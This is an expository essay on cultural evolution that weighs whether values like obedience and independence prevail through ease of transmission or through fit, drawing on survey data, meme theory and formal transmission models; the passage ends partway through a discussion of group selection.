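# Whether easily transmitted values prevail over better-fitting ones

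## What it means for a value to spread easily

Cultural evolution is the study of how ideas, skills, customs and values change in a population as people learn them from one another. One question in the field is whether values become common because they pass easily from person to person or because they suit the people who hold them better than the alternatives would.

Obedience and independence are convenient values to compare because researchers have asked adults on and off since the 1920s whether they want these qualities in children. In 1924, the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd asked 141 mothers in an American city, which they called Middletown, to pick the three most important qualities from a list of fifteen. Another team gave the same list to 333 women there in 1978. Alwin (1988), in *Historical Changes in Parental Orientations to Children*, found that the share choosing strict obedience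 fell from 45% to 17% between the two surveys, while the share choosing independence rose from 25% to 76%. The Policy Institute at King's College London, in *Good manners, obedience and unselfishness*, found a similar but later shift in Britain. Half of Britons called obedience especially important in 1998 and only 11% did in 2022, while the share saying the same of independence rose from 43% in 1990 to 53% in 2022. People could choose both qualities in these surveys, so a rise in one did not require a fall in the other.

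Independence may have become the preferred value because the case for it was catchier and parents picked it up from other parents, or because it suited a world of offices and universities. Alwin considered longer schooling, falling church attendance, the effect of the Second Vatican Council on American Catholics, and generations reacting against their own upbringing as possible explanations. He concluded that his data could not show whether changes in society had produced the new values or the reverse.

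### Values, transmissibility and fit

A value is a lasting standard by which a person judges actions or states of the world. The psychologist Schwartz (2022), whose scheme many surveys use, points out that values reach across situations, whereas norms and attitudes usually concern a specific action or object. Obedience is one of the examples in the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023): it can matter at school, at work, in sport, in politics or at home. A liking for olives is only a taste, since it sets no standard for anything else. The claim that obedient children earn more is a factual belief, and somebody could check it. (Schwartz does call values "beliefs", but he means beliefs bound up with feeling and aimed at desirable goals.)

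*Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) separates ends from means. In its model, a person decides by combining knowledge of which actions lead to which outcomes with a number for how desirable each outcome is in itself. Only the second concerns values. This distinction makes the survey evidence harder to interpret. The General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, asks which quality a child most needs to learn "to prepare him or her for life". A father who answers "to think for himself" because employers now want it may have changed his mind only about means. Some of the century's shift from obedience to independence could reflect such changes, and the percentages alone cannot show how much.

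Transmissibility is how often people adopt a value after contact with someone who holds it or a message that expresses it. Shareability is how often people pass a message on, whether or not anyone adopts the value in it. For example, a million people may forward a sermon as a joke without adopting its values. Retention is how long a person keeps a value after adopting it.

People use "fit" in three senses. A value can serve its holder, serve the holder's group, or be one the holder would endorse on reflection. A readiness to die in battle, for example, may serve an army but ruin the soldier. Rigoli and Lennon's running example is the French serf of the High Middle Ages. The local lord administered justice and punished defiance, so, they suggest, serfs came to value obedience to authority. That value served the serf by keeping him out of trouble, but he might not have endorsed it after seeing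 other ways to live.

A value can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Enthusiasm for austere living might catch on in January and be gone by March, showing high transmissibility but poor retention. A family's religious scruples might last each member's lifetime without spreading to a single neighbour. On fit, Perry, Carter and colleagues (2022) argue in *What makes inventions become traditions?* that an obvious benefit is neither necessary nor sufficient for a behaviour to spread. For example, a disabled chimpanzee learned to scratch his back with a vine because he couldn't do it with his hands, and young chimpanzees who could use their hands took up the habit. This case shows that a habit can be copied without benefit, but not that something as weighty as a moral standard can be.

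### How people pick up values

People want some things from birth, such as food and the absence of pain. They acquire most of their values later, and Rigoli and Lennon describe two ways this can happen.

One way a value can spread is through reward and punishment. In one experiment, rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then gave the rats sugar together with a chemical that made them sick, so that the sugar lost its appeal. The rats still kept pressing a lever that produced only the cue. They had come to value the cue for itself, not just as a sign of something good. Children can learn in a similar way by watching others. Those who only saw other children get a cue followed by a reward later worked for the cue too. Tales and rumours may have the same effect on a whole community.

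The other is imitation of what people want. Children aged three to five did no better on a task when a correct answer earned them a plastic disc. After they watched other children receive discs, without seeing what those children had done to earn them, the discs did improve their performance. Rigoli and Lennon interpret this as the children inferring that their peers wanted discs and coming to want them too. That is plausible, but values such as honesty or obedience may not spread in the same way as a desire for plastic discs, and an effect seen in a test session may not last a lifetime.

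When circumstances change, new rewards and punishments push people toward new values, but imitation tends to keep them holding the old ones, since most of the people they could copy haven't changed yet. Rigoli and Lennon use this to explain why some taboos survive long after anything rewarded them. In their account, people keep these taboos because other people keep them. So values that people learn through imitation can stop serving them, while values learned through reward continue to roughly match what serves the holder, at least as far as basic wants go.

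How easily a value spreads also depends on whom people learn it from. Transmission is vertical when a child learns from a parent, oblique when the child learns from another adult of the older generation, such as a teacher, and horizontal when people learn from their peers. A mother who demands obedience because her own mother did learned that value vertically. If she changes her mind after talking to other mothers at the school gate, the transmission is horizontal. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that horizontal transmission produces faster change than vertical. Parents pass on values while their children are growing up, but friends and colleagues can change an adult's values at any time.

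People are selective about what and whom they copy. Content bias is a tendency to adopt or pass on an idea because of its content rather than who holds it or how many people do. Conformity is a disproportionate tendency to adopt whatever the majority holds. For example, if 60% of a town prizes independence, a newcomer who copies one resident at random has a 60% chance of adopting that value, while a conformist newcomer has a higher chance. Children also prefer to copy people who are like them, skilled, high in status or trying to teach.

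Perry and colleagues give reasons to think that how easily a value spreads depends on the people and the time. New behaviours catch on more readily when they are simple, easy to observe, easy to try out and compatible with what people already think, and each of these depends on the audience. Family planning, for example, is hard to observe where talk of sex is taboo. A little novelty now helps a scientific idea spread, but novelty once counted against an idea because it marked a departure from tradition.

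### The basic equation

Suppose that everyone in a population holds one of two values, and that p is the share holding independence. The rest, 1 − p, hold obedience. People mix at random. Holders of independence convert holders of obedience at a rate a, so the flow toward independence is a·p(1 − p): it takes one person of each kind for a conversion to happen. The flow back is b·p(1 − p), where b is the rate at which obedience converts the other side. Subtract one from the other, write s for the difference a − b, and the result is

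dp/dt = s·p(1 − p)

The left side is the speed at which the share changes. The number s is the copying advantage, the difference between the rates at which holders of each value convert holders of the other. The share follows an S-shaped curve over time. It changes slowly at the start, when few people hold the value and can pass it on, fastest when the population is evenly split, and slowly again at the end, when hardly anyone is left to convert.

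The odds, p divided by 1 − p, grow by a steady percentage. Going from 1% to 50% means going from odds of 1 to 99 to even odds, a 99-fold rise that takes 4.6/s years (4.6 is the natural logarithm of 99). If s is 0.1 a year, the value needs about 46 years to get from 1% to half the population. If s is 0.02, it needs about 230. Going from 50% to 99% takes equally long. At either rate, the population heads toward fixation, the state in which everyone holds the same variant. Any advantage, however small, is enough if it lasts. That is a lot to assume over 230 years, because transmissibility depends so much on the audience. The equation also leaves out chance, conformity and people who drop a value without anyone converting them, which richer models include.

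In Middletown, the odds of independence against strict obedience rose about eightfold in 54 years. If these had been the only two competing values, which they weren't, s would have been roughly 0.04 a year. But this figure only describes how fast the odds changed. It would be the same if each mother had worked out her view alone, without copying another.

The shape of the adoption curve could help show whether a value is spreading from person to person. Perry and colleagues explain that when a person's chance of adopting something does not depend on how many others have adopted it, the curve climbs quickly at first and then levels off. An S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, suggests that earlier adopters are bringing in later ones. But two surveys half a century apart give only two points, and either curve could fit them.

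A copying advantage is always relative to a particular rival, and real contests also have more than two entrants. *What Should Children Learn?* (Demo Memo, 2022), a blog analysis of the General Social Survey, reports what Americans considered the most important thing for a child to learn. Between 1986 and 2021, obedience fell from 23% to 6%, while hard work rose from 11% to 25% and helping others from 14% to 21%. Thinking for oneself slipped from 51% to 47%. (The Society Pages, summarizing a study of the same survey up to 2018, also reports that autonomy fell and hard work rose.) Thinking for oneself was still gaining on obedience at about 0.04 a year, just as in Middletown, but it was losing ground to hard work and helping others.

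### Slow and fast selection

The same equation also describes how a value can spread without persuasion. If every child takes the parents' value and keeps it for life, and holders of independence raise more surviving children than holders of obedience, the share p follows the same S-shaped curve. Here s is the difference between the two groups' population growth rates.

In *The Cultural Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, Birch and Heyes (2020) distinguish two processes. In Cultural Selection 1, the slow process, a trait spreads because its bearers have more offspring, who learn it from them. They give the example of dolphins in Shark Bay, Australia, that wear sponges on their beaks to probe the sea floor for food. Daughters learn the technique from their mothers, and there is evidence that mothers who use it have more young, though Birch and Heyes note that nobody has yet confirmed that the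 technique is spreading for this reason. In Cultural Selection 2, the fast process, a trait spreads because its bearers attract more learners, whether or not they have more children. Groups can also compete in both ways, by outgrowing their neighbours or by drawing in migrants who learn their ways.

If a generation lasts thirty years, births alone could produce an s of 0.04 only if parents who prize independence raised more than three times as many surviving children as parents who prize obedience, and every one of those children kept the value. An s of 0.1 would require twenty times as many. The British figures are more direct evidence against births as the explanation. The Policy Institute found that among Britons of the pre-war generation, the share calling obedience essential fell from 56% in 1999 to 24% in 2022. These people were all born long before 1999, so unless those who believed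 in obedience died much faster than the rest, many of them changed their minds.

That rules out slow selection as the main explanation for this pair, but it doesn't establish fast selection, because people can change their minds when their own circumstances change as well as when they copy someone.

The distinction is central to the dispute because the two processes link spread to fit in different ways. Under slow selection, a value spreads far only if it helps its holders, or their group, to survive and have children. That is a narrow sort of fit, and it guarantees neither happiness nor endorsement on reflection. Under fast selection, a value needs only learners, so its spread depends on how they choose what to learn and from whom. Birch and Heyes mainly have skills in mind, although their definition of a cultural trait includes values. An apprentice toolmaker who seeks out whoever makes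 the most symmetrical axes will probably learn to make good axes, because symmetry goes with good technique. It is much less clear what similar sign could guide someone deciding whether to prize obedience. People may copy the values of the rich or the admired, whose success could have had nothing to do with those values.

There are four main answers to which values win. The copying answer, which underlies the idea of memes, is that values are replicators (things whose own features affect how many copies of them come to exist), and the value that converts people fastest wins, whatever its effect on them. The suitability answer is that values win when they serve people in the conditions they live in. The sociologist Melvin Kohn took this view. *The intergenerational reproduction of self-direction at work* describes how he traced differences in what parents wanted for their children to how much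 independent judgement the parents' jobs allowed. The reconstruction answer is that people rebuild a value from what they see and hear instead of copying it exactly, and their minds keep changing it in the same direction, a tendency known as cultural attraction. The argument answer is that some moral opinions win because the reasons for them are better, and enough people who weigh those reasons are persuaded.

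## The case that values spread like replicators

The idea that values spread like replicators comes from biology. A gene becomes more common if its effects lead to more copies of it, even if they don't make the animal's life any better. Supporters of this idea think the same is true of ideas, including values. They accept that many common values are useful, but think people also copy values for other reasons.

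### Memes

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that life anywhere in the universe would evolve because some replicators survive better than others. Genes happen to be the main replicators on Earth, but he thought human culture had produced another, which he named the meme. A meme is anything people pass on by imitation, in a broad sense that includes speech and writing. His examples include tunes, catchphrases, clothing fashions and ways of building arches.

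Dawkins listed three qualities that make a meme successful: longevity (how long a copy lasts), fecundity (how many further copies it produces), and copying-fidelity (how accurate those copies are). He thought fecundity mattered much more than the longevity of any single copy. For a value, fecundity corresponds roughly to transmissibility, and the longevity of a copy in someone's head to retention. Dawkins pointed out that a meme can spread fast and still vanish, as stiletto heels did, while Jewish religious laws have lasted for thousands of years with the help of written records.

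Dawkins's main example is the idea of God. Some of his colleagues wanted to know how religion had helped people survive and have children, and he replied that it need not have helped them do either. The idea appeals to people because it offers an answer to troubling questions about existence and suggests that the next world may put right the injustices of this one. Natural selection may explain why human brains find such things appealing, but once those brains exist, an idea that appeals to them can spread without benefiting anyone's genes. Whether God exists is a question of fact rather than value, but the same reasoning would apply to piety, which is a value.

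Dawkins saw a difficulty in saying that memes compete, because most have no definite rivals, whereas a gene has rivals for the same place on a chromosome. He suggested that memes compete instead for people's attention, airtime and shelf space. The basic equation assumes that whoever adopts one value gives up the other, so how well it applies depends on whether the two values are rivals. Obedience and independence compete when a teenager wants to stay out late, but kindness to animals may compete with obedience only for a parent's time.

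Dawkins also admitted to being on "shaky ground" about fidelity, because people usually change an idea when they pass it on. He therefore counted as the meme only what all the versions have in common. Two biologists may explain Darwin's theory differently, but they share a core that makes it the same theory. Critics who think that minds rebuild ideas instead of copying them find this unconvincing. Dawkins used words such as "selfish" as shorthand for what selection does, since memes have no aims. People do have foresight, and he ended his chapter with the qualified hope that this sets them apart from blind replicators, which cannot give up a short-term advantage for a long-term one.

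### Ideas that spread at their holders' expense

In *The meme's eye view*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore explained how useless or harmful ideas could get started. Early humans who were good at imitation picked up useful skills, such as new ways of making tools, so other people benefited from copying them. But someone who copies a skilled toolmaker may also copy his head-dress, songs and burial rites. The ability to imitate spreads because it is useful, but it also lets useless habits spread. Copying a popular habit might even be fatal, so Blackmore expected natural selection to make people choosier about what they copy.

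In *The Meme Machine* (1999), Blackmore applied this idea to celibacy, birth control and adoption, which are hard to explain by their benefit to a person's genes alone. According to Publishers Weekly's review, she argued that people with few or no children have more energy left for passing ideas to others. She explained altruism similarly. Helpers gain influence over the people they help, and so spread their own values, including the value they place on helping. In this case, the harm to a person's genetic success is no reason to regret the value. A woman may have less to give her own children because she is generous, and still endorse her generosity on reflection.

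Blackmore counted something as a meme only if people imitate it. Learning through reward and punishment doesn't qualify, because the learner copies nothing. In her example, small birds called tits learned to open milk bottles when a pecked top drew their attention to a bottle and they worked out the trick for themselves. By this standard, a medieval serf who came to value obedience because his lord punished defiance had not acquired a meme, but a son who copied the value from him had acquired one. So the copying account, at least in Blackmore's version, explains only some of the ways people acquire values.

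In a 1999 lecture, the philosopher Daniel Dennett applied to memes a classification that biologists use for organisms that live in or on others. Parasites reduce the host's fitness, commensals make no difference to it, and mutualists increase it. He expected to find memes of all three kinds. By fitness he meant success in leaving descendants, so a parasitic meme might still make its holder happy.

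He also described how people's aims can drift away from anything that natural selection favoured. A woman with a sweet tooth buys a cookbook, which inspires her to enrol in a cookery course. The course is so badly organized that she starts a student protest, and her success leads to an invitation to head a movement for educational reform. Each new aim appeals to her because of one she already had, but the last is unrelated to her taste for sweets.

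Dennett called the meme itself the final beneficiary of cultural evolution. He offered this as a point of view from which researchers could compare explanations, including the ordinary one that people keep ideas they find useful, and said he didn't intend it as a bold claim about the facts. His argument gives researchers a reason to look for parasitic values, but no estimate of how many there are.

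### Kunnas's five marks of a replicating value

Kunnas made a much stronger claim in *Values Are Replicators*, a personal essay that reports no data of its own. It is worth considering because it deals with values in particular, while Dawkins and Blackmore wrote about culture in general. Kunnas argues that people don't choose their values, and that values occupy people much as viruses occupy cells. A preference for chocolate over vanilla is different, since nobody builds an identity on it or punishes a friend for disagreeing. According to the essay, a replicating value has five marks, which a committed vegan could illustrate:

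- **Transmissibility pressure:** she urgently wants other people to become vegans.
- **Identity integration:** being a vegan is part of who she thinks she is, so giving it up would feel like losing herself.
- **Social enforcement:** her vegan friends would shun her if she went back to eating meat.
- **Immune system:** she has replies ready that end an argument before she has considered it.
- **Self-model construction:** she believes that compassion and evidence led her to veganism, and this story hides how she really came by it.

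The first mark could make a value easier to transmit, and the others could make people more likely to keep it. The five marks are a plausible list of ways a value might gain a copying advantage, but they work less well as a test for replicators. A catchy tune is a meme in Dawkins's sense, and it has none of them. And if a woman became a vegan after months of careful reasoning, her veganism might well have the first four. If she had concluded that farming causes terrible suffering, she would naturally want other people to stop supporting it.

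The fifth mark is also a problem because Kunnas treats a person's belief that she reasoned her way to a value as camouflage, so nothing she reports about her own thinking could count against the theory. The essay also concludes that elections reward the most transmissible values over the most adaptive ones. That conclusion needs evidence about how values spread, which the five marks don't provide.

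### When a harmful trait can spread

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson turned the general idea into models. Their paper *A Simple Dual Inheritance Model* (1976) defined fitness as how effectively a trait propagates itself. A behaviour that depends on both genes and learning then has two kinds of fitness, and the version that leads to the most children may not attract the most learners. Parents pass on genes in equal shares at conception, whereas people learn culture over many years and can learn it from outside the family. A person might therefore gain learners by putting less effort into raising children. Boyd and Richerson suggested celibate priesthoods as a possible example.

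They did not think culture as a whole could be harmful in this way. Natural selection can still act on the capacity to learn, so in their models, what people learn must help them reproduce on average, even if particular traits don't.

A simple calculation shows how a harmful trait could spread. Suppose that children learn a trait from a parent with probability v, and otherwise from some other adult. Holders of the trait have fewer children than everyone else, by a fraction s. (In the basic equation, s was the copying advantage, but here it is a cost.) Other people's children copy holders more readily than they copy non-holders, by a fraction t. While the trait is rare, the number of holders changes in each generation by a factor of

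v(1 − s) + (1 − v)(1 + t) = 1 − v·s + (1 − v)t

The trait spreads when this is greater than 1, which means that

(1 − v)t > v·s

The left side is what the trait gains through people outside the family, and the right side is what it loses through parents. For example, let v be 0.6 and s be 0.2. In a population of constant size, 100 holders have 80 children instead of 100, and 60% of those 80 learn from their parents, which makes 48 new holders. To keep the number of holders at 100, the original holders need another 52 learners from other families. They would get 40 if children copied them no more readily than anyone else, so they need 30% more than that, and the trait spreads if t is above 0.3.

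Under these assumptions, even complete celibacy could spread from a small beginning. For celibacy, s is 1, so t would have to exceed 1.5. Children would then have to copy a celibate adult more than two and a half times as readily as anyone else. Prestige could raise t. Collins's *Maladaptive ideas* quotes a book in which Boyd and Richerson suggest that beliefs that help people become educated professionals can spread even if those people have fewer children.

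The condition is a weak-selection version, so it describes the whole course of the spread only when s and t are small. With larger values, a trait can start to spread and then stop. If v is 0.6, s is 0.2 and t is 0.4, the trait rises from a low level but settles at half the population. Once the trait is common, the few people without it gain more by having more children than they lose by attracting fewer learners. With these values of v and s, the trait needs a t above 0.3 to start spreading and above 0.6 to take over completely. The two thresholds are much closer when the effects are small. If s is 0.02, they are 0.030 and about 0.032.

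Richerson and Boyd published a formal model of harmful traits in 1984. According to Sano and Takezawa (2025), children in the model could learn from adults other than their parents and imitated the harmful trait more readily. Sano and Takezawa simulated both features in a population of 1,000 people over 5,000 generations. In one case, people with the better trait had 10% more children, and 30% of children learned from someone other than a parent. When children copied the harmful trait twice as readily as the better one, it reached 89% of the population.

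The condition correctly predicts that the trait would spread in that case, since the gain is 0.3 and the loss is only about 0.06. The simulation also gave each child a 1% chance of switching traits at random. With that added, the full calculation behind the condition gives 90%, very close to the simulated result. If children copy the harmful trait only 5% more readily, the gain falls to 0.015 and the trait should fail to spread. Sano and Takezawa found that a bias of this size made little difference. With no bias, the harmful trait never exceeded about 20%, whatever the other settings within the range they considered realistic, so learning from people outside the family was not enough by itself to make it common.

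They also asked whether natural selection would lead children to learn from adults other than their parents. In most conditions, selection kept the share of such learning between about 10% and 50%. The threshold depends heavily on this share. With an s of 0.2, t must be above 0.2 if the share is 50%, but above 1.8 if it is 10%.

The simple condition assumes that there are only two variants, that copying is free of errors, and that everyone relies on parents to the same degree. It also assumes that people learn once, as children, and never change their minds later or judge the trait on its merits. Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* also considers how selection interacts with people's own preferences and with what they learn for themselves. The condition counts having fewer children as the only harm, although a monk may find that celibacy serves him well in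 every way he cares about.

### Why copying could favour closed minds

Children in these calculations copy some traits more readily than others, but no trait changes how willing its holder is to copy. In *Cultural evolution developing its own rules*, Ghirlanda, Enquist and Nakamaru (2006) modelled what would happen if people also learned their openness to influence from one another. They wanted to know whether culture could go in any direction if genes had no influence on it. Their model suggested that it couldn't, because copying by itself favours people who influence others and are hard to influence.

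In the model, each person has two traits. Openness, r, is how ready the person is to copy others, and persuasiveness, q, is how good the person is at getting others to copy. Both lie between 0 and 1. The model then works as follows:

1. One person observes another, chosen at random.
2. The observer copies with a probability equal to the observer's openness multiplied by the other person's persuasiveness.
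3. An observer who copies takes on the other person's openness and persuasiveness, replacing their own.
4. The process repeats many times across the population.

Closed-mindedness builds up because people who have it rarely lose it. If two people are equally persuasive but one is open and the other closed, the open person soon copies somebody and loses the traits that made them open. The closed person keeps the same traits for a long time, which gives more people a chance to copy them.

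Ghirlanda, Acerbi and colleagues (2010), in *The Sometimes Evitable Route to Conservatism and Persuasiveness*, put this into a formula. Let R and Q be the population's average openness and persuasiveness. A person keeps a given pair of traits for 1/(r·Q) encounters on average, and in each of them someone else copies those traits with probability R·q. The expected number of copies is therefore

R·q / (r·Q)

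Suppose that average persuasiveness and average openness are both 0.5. An average person keeps the same traits for four encounters and produces one copy, so the traits neither spread nor decline. Raising that person's persuasiveness to its maximum of 1 produces two copies, while cutting their openness to 0.05 instead produces ten. Ghirlanda and colleagues concluded that being hard to persuade matters much more than being persuasive. In some versions of the model, openness collapsed even though persuasiveness never rose very high.

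The model includes only these two traits, but it applies to values if some values change how open and persuasive their holders are. A religious duty to seek converts may raise q, and a belief that doubt is a sin may lower r. Suppose holders of a strict value have a persuasiveness of 0.3 and an openness of 0.1, while holders of an easygoing value have a persuasiveness of 0.6 and an openness of 0.5. When an easygoing person observes a strict one, the chance of conversion is 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15. When a strict person observes an easygoing one, it is 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.06. The strict value has a copying advantage of 0.09 per encounter, even though its holders are only half as persuasive. By the basic equation, it would grow from 1% to half the population in about 50 encounters per person.

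So the model predicts that values that encourage conversion and forbid doubt will tend to displace values that do neither, and that forbidding doubt will usually have the larger effect. It also predicts that change will slow down afterwards. If two competing values both forbid doubt and hardly any of their holders will listen to the other side, neither can win many converts from the other, even if one is more persuasive. Which is more common could then depend for a long time on which arrived first.

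These predictions are too extreme, as Ghirlanda and his co-authors acknowledged, because real people don't end up rejecting everything new. In *Cultural evolution and individual development of openness and conservatism*, Acerbi, Enquist and Ghirlanda (2009) looked for what the earlier model was missing. They began with an even simpler model, in which people are born open but have to learn how to influence others. If a lifetime contains 100 encounters and each attempt to learn succeeds half the time, 46% of the population end up influential and closed, only 4% end up influential and open, and the rest never become influential. People who are both influential and open soon copy someone who is closed, and then stay closed until they die.

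They then changed the model so that people had to acquire many skills or qualities before others would want to copy them. A young person who closed their mind too early never became worth copying. With ten of these traits to learn, openness survived when each had a 25% chance of being passed on in a successful encounter, but largely disappeared when the chance was 50%, because a newcomer could then pick up both the traits and the closed mind from an older person in a few encounters. With fifty traits to learn, openness could last even when transmission was very efficient.

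The model therefore implies that a value that closes its holders' minds to everything may leave them with little that anyone wants to imitate. A value that forbids doubt only about itself would avoid that problem, because its holders could keep learning things that make people admire them. Acerbi and colleagues note that people become less open to new experiences as they age, which agrees with their model. But ageing could affect openness for other reasons, and the finding is about personality, so it doesn't show that doctrines against doubt spread well.

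In surveys, strict obedience lost ground to independence in Middletown, and obedience lost support even among Britons born before the war. This is awkward for the model, because a value that teaches children not to question their elders seems likely to resist change better than one that encourages them to think for themselves and consider alternatives. The model can accommodate this if obedient people resist their peers but readily follow authorities, and the authorities changed their minds first. But nobody could have known that from the value's content alone, because the prediction depends on measuring how open people are, and to whom.

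### Applying the models to real values

In all of these models, the researcher chooses the numbers that decide the outcome. If t is large enough, a harmful trait spreads, and if a value lowers openness enough, it displaces its rivals. The models show that these results follow from the assumptions, but not that the conditions are common for real values. Boyd and Richerson compared their early models to parables, simple stories whose lessons may not apply to any real society.

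More recently, Acerbi and de Courson found in *Weak content preferences stabilize culture* that even a weak preference for the content of one variant can decide where a culture settles, as long as the preference is steady and the other social influences favour no particular direction. This supports one part of the case, because it means a small copying advantage could matter a great deal. But they count being effective as a feature of content, along with being memorable or easy to transmit, so their result would hold equally well if people steadily preferred values that served them.

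To apply the harmful-trait condition to a real value, researchers would need to know how much people learn it from their parents, how it affects the number of children its holders have, and how much more readily outsiders copy them than the holders of a rival value. In *Hanging On To The Edges*, Daniel Nettle (2017) remarked that after about forty years of Darwinian theories of culture, social science journals were still not full of measurements of cultural fitness. This is partly because it is difficult to decide what to count, and *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) still lists what a meme is as an unsettled question. For example, a mother who wants her son to come when she calls and a mother who wants her son never to question her might both choose "obedience" from a survey list, and a researcher would have to decide whether they held copies of the same value.

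## The case that values prevail because they suit their holders

Many researchers think that values become common because they are useful. On this view, parents stopped demanding strict obedience because it no longer prepared children for the lives ahead of them, and it hardly mattered how catchy the case for independence was. These researchers disagree about whether a value has to help everyone in a shared activity, suit a person's own circumstances, or help a group outlast its neighbours.

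### Values that solve problems of cooperation

In *Seven Moral Rules Found All Around the World*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) argue that morality is a collection of solutions to the problems of living together. They take these problems from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which one person's best choice depends on what others choose. They derive seven values from the problems: helping relatives, being loyal to one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property.

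A dispute over property shows how such a value can benefit its holders. Suppose two herders want a waterhole that is worth 10 to whoever controls it, and the loser of a fight suffers harm equal to 30. If both fight and each is equally likely to win, each can expect (10 − 30)/2, or −10. If both accept that the first to arrive keeps the waterhole, one gets 10 and the other gets 0. The latecomer has no reason to break the rule, because if the owner fights back, he can expect −10 instead of 0. Respect for property therefore benefits its holders as long as other people share it, and it benefits the group by preventing fights. But a rule that the latecomer always takes over would prevent fights equally well in this calculation, so usefulness alone doesn't determine which rule people adopt.

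The theory predicts that people everywhere will regard the seven behaviours as good. To test this, Curry and colleagues searched an archive of ethnographies for passages about morality in 60 societies from around the world, and found 3,460 paragraphs in 603 sources. Two of the researchers read them all and recorded whether each one presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had picked out. Agreement between the two sets of codes was 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was only 0.14 for dividing disputed goods, because the third coder had counted sharing of any kind as an example of it. The three then discussed their differences until they agreed.

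They collected 962 moral judgements, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft as a show of dominance. Even there, seven other passages supported respect for property.

The coding rules made favourable results more likely because they counted a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. The records also contained evidence for only 4.4 of the seven values in the average society, and tended to contain evidence for more of them where the archive held more text. Still, if many societies condemned loyalty or courage, some of them should have turned up in a search of this size.

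Values that exist everywhere can't explain why one society differs from another, or from its own past. Curry and colleagues group obedience with deference to superiors, so their theory predicts some respect for it in both 1924 and 1978, but its ranking against other qualities changed in Middletown between those years. Curry and colleagues had the impression that societies rank the seven values differently, with some putting family before group and others the reverse, and they predict that the ranking depends on which problems of cooperation people face most. They could not test this prediction because their data recorded only whether a value was present. The survey also doesn't rule out the copying answer, since a value could be universal partly because children everywhere find it easy to learn.

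A value can also suit each of its holders without doing the group any good. *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations* (Avataneo, Norman and Persico, 2025) models people who meet at random and play a game whose payoffs represent evolutionary success. Each player has a moral principle that affects how satisfying they find each outcome, and so can affect what they choose. A fair-minded player, for example, gets extra satisfaction from equal outcomes. A principle is stable if its holders get payoffs at least as high as everyone else's, not counting the moral satisfaction, even after a few people with a different principle appear.

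Avataneo and colleagues translated five kinds of moral concern into this form: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. These were enough to produce every stable pattern of behaviour in the two-person games they studied, and each game had at least two stable principles. But some stable principles left the population no better off than one whose players cared only about their own payoffs. A principle could be stable even when it was so strong that players ignored the payoffs, but then it never made the population better off. So even when selection favours values that serve their holders, it can leave a society with moral commitments that don't benefit it as a whole.

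### Values that suit material conditions

In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel argued that people who can't count on food, income or safety give priority to order, authority and a close-knit group, while people who take survival for granted care more about choosing how to live, expressing themselves and tolerating others. In their account, people form their basic values when young, so a country's values change mainly as generations raised in security replace generations that were not. Here, a value fits if it serves the person who holds it. Someone living close to hunger needs the protection of a group and has fewer chances to use a freedom to choose.

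*Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), by the historian Ian Morris, explains values mainly by how societies get their energy. Morris thought that societies did better when their values suited their source of energy. Foragers capture little energy per person, live in small groups and tend to dislike inequality. Farming societies captured more but depended on heavy labour and large hierarchies, and their members came to accept kings, masters and the authority of husbands. Societies that burn fossil fuels need educated, mobile workers, and people in them tend to favour political and sexual equality and to condemn violence. Morris was mainly concerned with whether values suited the group, and a peasant's deference may have done more for the estate than for the peasant. Classical Athens is a difficult case for this theory, because its citizens lived largely by farming but prized political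 equality among themselves, although they kept slaves and gave women no vote.

The World Values Survey, a series of polls that began in 1981, allows a partial test. Its questions include which qualities children should learn, such as obedience and independence. In 2000, Inglehart and Wayne Baker compared 65 societies and found that economic development went with more secular and more tolerant values, as the security account predicts. They also found that countries at similar levels of development differed in their values depending on whether their religious history was Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox or Confucian.

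Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers from about 406,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Countries with similar incomes per person held similar values throughout the period, which supports the material account. But as the world grew richer, national values moved further apart. The gap widened most over tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries diverged from the rest. For example, Australians came to think obedience less important for children, while Pakistanis came to think it more important. Geographic distance also became a better predictor of how much two countries' values differed.

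If rising incomes changed values in the same way everywhere, poorer countries should at least have moved in the same direction as richer ones. Supporters of the security account can reply that average income is a poor measure of how safe people feel, and that values formed in youth may lag prosperity by decades. Both replies are reasonable, but neither explains why neighbouring countries became more alike. Those countries may have copied one another, or they may share a religion, a kind of government or a history of conflict. The surveys can't separate these explanations. Any comparison of countries has this problem, because two societies that learned a value from a common source aren't independent evidence that their conditions produced it.

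Another difficulty is that many Britons born before the war stopped calling obedience essential when they were well past youth. Improved security could still have changed their minds, but the idea that people settle their basic values when young does not predict such a large change late in life.

More recently, Avataneo and colleagues predicted from their model that more market-oriented societies would put more weight on sanctity and less on care. Their comparison of countries in the World Values Survey supported both predictions. Market orientation concerns how people make their living and deal with strangers, not how wealthy or safe they are, so the result supports the general idea that values respond to conditions but not Inglehart and Welzel's version in particular.

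### Groups that outlast their neighbours

Competition between groups might decide which rule becomes common when several would each work once everyone followed them, as with the two rules for the waterhole. Supporters of cultural group selection argue that groups with more useful norms tend to outlast other groups, absorb them or attract their members. In this theory, a norm fits if it serves the group, so it can succeed even if it harms many of the people who follow it.

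Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, give the example of the Nuer and the Dinka, two cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan. The Nuer had different customs about bridewealth, the payments a groom's family makes to the bride's, and these held together larger tribes, which could field more fighters. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the Nuer expanded rapidly at the expense of the Dinka, many of whom joined Nuer tribes after losing.

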